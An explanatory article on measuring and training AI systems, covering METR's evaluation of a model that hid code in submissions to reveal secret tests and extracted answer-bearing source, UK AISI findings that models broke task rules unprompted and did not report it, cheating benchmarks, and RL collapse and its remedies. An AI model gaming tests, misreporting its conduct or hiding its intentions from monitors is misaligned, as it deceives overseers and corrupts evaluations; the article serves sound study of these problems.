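In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate reported by METR (2026) therefore depends on how the cheating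 counts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the highest estimate probably reflects the cheating. A loop that counted those runs as successes would train its next model to cheat. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

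The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models hacking tasks with explicit rules, and all five sometimes broke the rules without being prompted to. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), the models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

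Other tests show much larger differences between models. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranges from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases in Gray Swan's test, compared with 11% on CheatBench, so a model's rate depends heavily on the test. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can also change the rate.

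These tests measure finished models, so they do not show directly what caused the behaviour. IT Brew links it to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. That is plausible, because such training would have rewarded a model for finding any shortcut that passed the checks.

### Decline under a reward that still measures the task

Training can also go wrong without reward hacking. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve competitive-programming problems with REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. In a single diagnostic run, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, even though the problems and the reward stayed the same.

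These figures are very noisy. Each step's accuracy comes from 16 programs for one randomly chosen problem, so an easy problem can look like a peak and a hard one like a collapse. Lin also restarted training from versions of the model saved during the run. The version from step 150, which Lin describes as collapsed, had 41% accuracy at its first step and averaged 24% over the next 20. The version from the peak averaged 27%. So by step 150 the model had apparently lost much less ability than the original curve suggests.

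Lin then tested two remedies in longer experiments, each with ten rounds of up to 20 steps. The first, early stopping, starts each round from the best saved version of the previous round and runs for three more steps than it took to reach that version, with a minimum of 8. The second replaces REINFORCE with GRPO.

| Method | Accuracy after ten rounds | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
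| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

Both remedies seem to help, but combining them did not reliably help more. Two of the three combined runs did slightly better than GRPO alone, but the third fell from about 33% to zero in its last round. On a smaller model with 3 billion weights, REINFORCE reached 4.9%, GRPO 6.8% and early stopping 8.2%.

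The untrained 7-billion-weight model scored 25.0% in a separate test, so there is no evidence that any of these methods improved it, and they may only have limited the damage.

Lin argues that GRPO preserves gains between rounds but does not prevent collapse within a round, because accuracy ended about 17 points below its peak with both methods. But the highest of 20 noisy readings will exceed the last one even if accuracy stays constant. With a standard deviation of 9 points, the expected gap would also be about 17 points.

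The apparent damage from training varied across Lin's other tests. After five rounds of REINFORCE, models averaged 12.3% on one set of Python problems, about half the untrained model's score. On another set, models trained for the same number of rounds averaged 41.5%, compared with 34.2% for a model more than four times as large without this training. The experiments show that continued training can be unstable, but not how large the decline usually is.

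### Entropy collapse

Lin's explanation is that the model's outputs become too narrow. Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more probable, along with any details in them that didn't contribute to their success. As the model repeats these answers, it tries fewer alternatives and is less likely to find a better one.

Researchers track this narrowing through entropy, the average uncertainty in the model's choice of the next token:

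H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and p is the probability of each. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. In entropy collapse, the entropy falls close to zero early in training.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues found for the relation between performance R and entropy:

R = −a·e^H + b

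The constants a and b are fitted to the training run. The formula implies that the model improves by using up its entropy and reaches a ceiling of b − a when none remains. If entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the model has made 87% of the gain possible under the formula.

Low entropy also slows learning directly. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes a result showing that entropy limits the size of the training gradient. In GRPO, for instance, a group of identical answers produces no update. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that low entropy throughout training led to worse results, but low entropy only in the final steps did little harm.

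However, a model can improve without losing entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and added a reward for variety whenever entropy fell below its original level. The model's accuracy on a maths competition kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the added reward, whose accuracy quickly levelled off. Cui and colleagues' formula therefore seems to describe ordinary training rather than a general limit.

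Jin and colleagues also found that making more updates from each batch of answers raised the training reward but added less than one point to test accuracy, while pass@64 fell. Training made the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers, and the difference in confidence between them shrank. That could be a particular problem for loops that use the model's own confidence as a reward.

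High entropy can also be harmful. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes "entropy explosion", in which outputs become so random that noise obscures the learning signal. Clip-Higher, a common remedy for entropy collapse, raises the upper clipping limit so that the probabilities of rare tokens can increase more. It prevented collapse, but progress still stalled later.

Narrowing explains a plateau in accuracy better than a fall to zero. A model stuck on a few kinds of answer should keep solving the problems those answers solve, and small gradients should leave it roughly where it is. A fall to zero therefore probably also involves updates that damage working behaviour. Lin suggests monitoring entropy as an early warning, but the experimental evidence comes from accuracy curves, which do not test this explanation directly.

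### Losses that the score does not measure

Lin also warns that small losses in abilities the loop does not score can add up over many rounds, but the experimental evidence for this is weak. Models trained on Python for three or five rounds solved about 15% to 24% of a set of C++ problems, but there is no result for the untrained model to compare them with. The trained models solved almost none of the problems written in languages other than English, but the larger model without this training also solved almost none.

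Jin and colleagues' maths-only training had mixed effects on other abilities. As entropy fell, the model tended to get worse at following instructions (a correlation of 0.63 between entropy and score) but better at programming (−0.89). Training on one subject can therefore help with another, and only a separate test can show which abilities have suffered. When Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, its HellaSwag accuracy fell, which is clearer evidence of a loss that the training signal does not measure.

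### What each remedy fixes

A KL penalty, which penalises a model for moving away from the original, slows over-optimisation but does not correct the evaluator's mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, models trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at the same distance from the original. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping early, although they caution that this may depend on the settings. Staying close to the original does not guarantee safety either, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

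A penalty can preserve damage if it pulls the model towards a damaged version of itself. Lin trained models for three rounds, and in each round the penalty pulled the model towards its state at the end of the previous round. Final accuracy was 22% without a penalty, 8% with a constant penalty and 0% with one that grew over time, though these readings are noisy too. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) leaves out the penalty, citing work that found its effect on reasoning tasks was often negligible or counterproductive.

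**Stopping at the peak** avoids later damage, but it doesn't raise the peak, and it requires knowing where the peak is. If the score measures the task, the loop can find the peak by averaging enough readings to rule out a lucky one. If the model is exploiting the score, the score will keep rising past the peak, so finding it takes a separate, more trustworthy measure, such as the small set of problems with known answers that Shafayat and colleagues used.

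**Fresh held-out tests.** New questions show whether a model has merely learned the old ones or found their answers, and are especially useful when the old answers are public. NIST, the US standards agency, found GPT-5 and o3 solving some security exercises with solutions from the internet. SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness, because newer versions of the same software already contain the bug fixes a model is supposed to write.

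Fresh questions do not stop a trick that works on any question, such as reading the hidden tests. Stopping it requires blocking access to the hidden tests or inspecting what the model did. Held-out tests can also cover abilities that the reward ignores, so they are the most direct way to detect losses in those abilities.

Averaging the scores of several evaluators reduces their random errors. With one evaluator whose errors vary as much as true quality does, half of the winner's lead is real. With four evaluators whose errors are independent, the share rises to 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four evaluators raise the share only to 62%, and no number of evaluators can raise it above 67%. Evaluators built from similar models or data are likely to share mistakes, and Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to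 real settings. A proof checker and a human reviewer are more likely to make different mistakes than two copies of the same language model.

**Updating the evaluator.** New judgments of the model's latest outputs address the problem that training has moved it beyond what the evaluator knows. Gao and colleagues estimate that replacing the reward model at k equally spaced points over a total distance d adds

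β·d·ln k

to the final gold score. Refreshing it does not reduce ordinary random error, which affects α. If the formula held for any k, ten reward models in succession would allow a peak gain ten times as high as one. That is unrealistic, because it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the model has as much left to learn each time. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail when the intervals become too short.

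For now, a loop that works on open-ended tasks probably still needs people to supply the new judgments that keep its evaluator up to date. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Changing the evaluator also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, unless the loop keeps an old test alongside the new one.

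Punishing detected cheating trains away the kinds the detector catches, but any kinds it misses still earn the reward. METR therefore says it could become more worried about future models that show far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. METR credits OpenAI for not training on the model's written reasoning, because that would pressure the model to conceal its intentions there.
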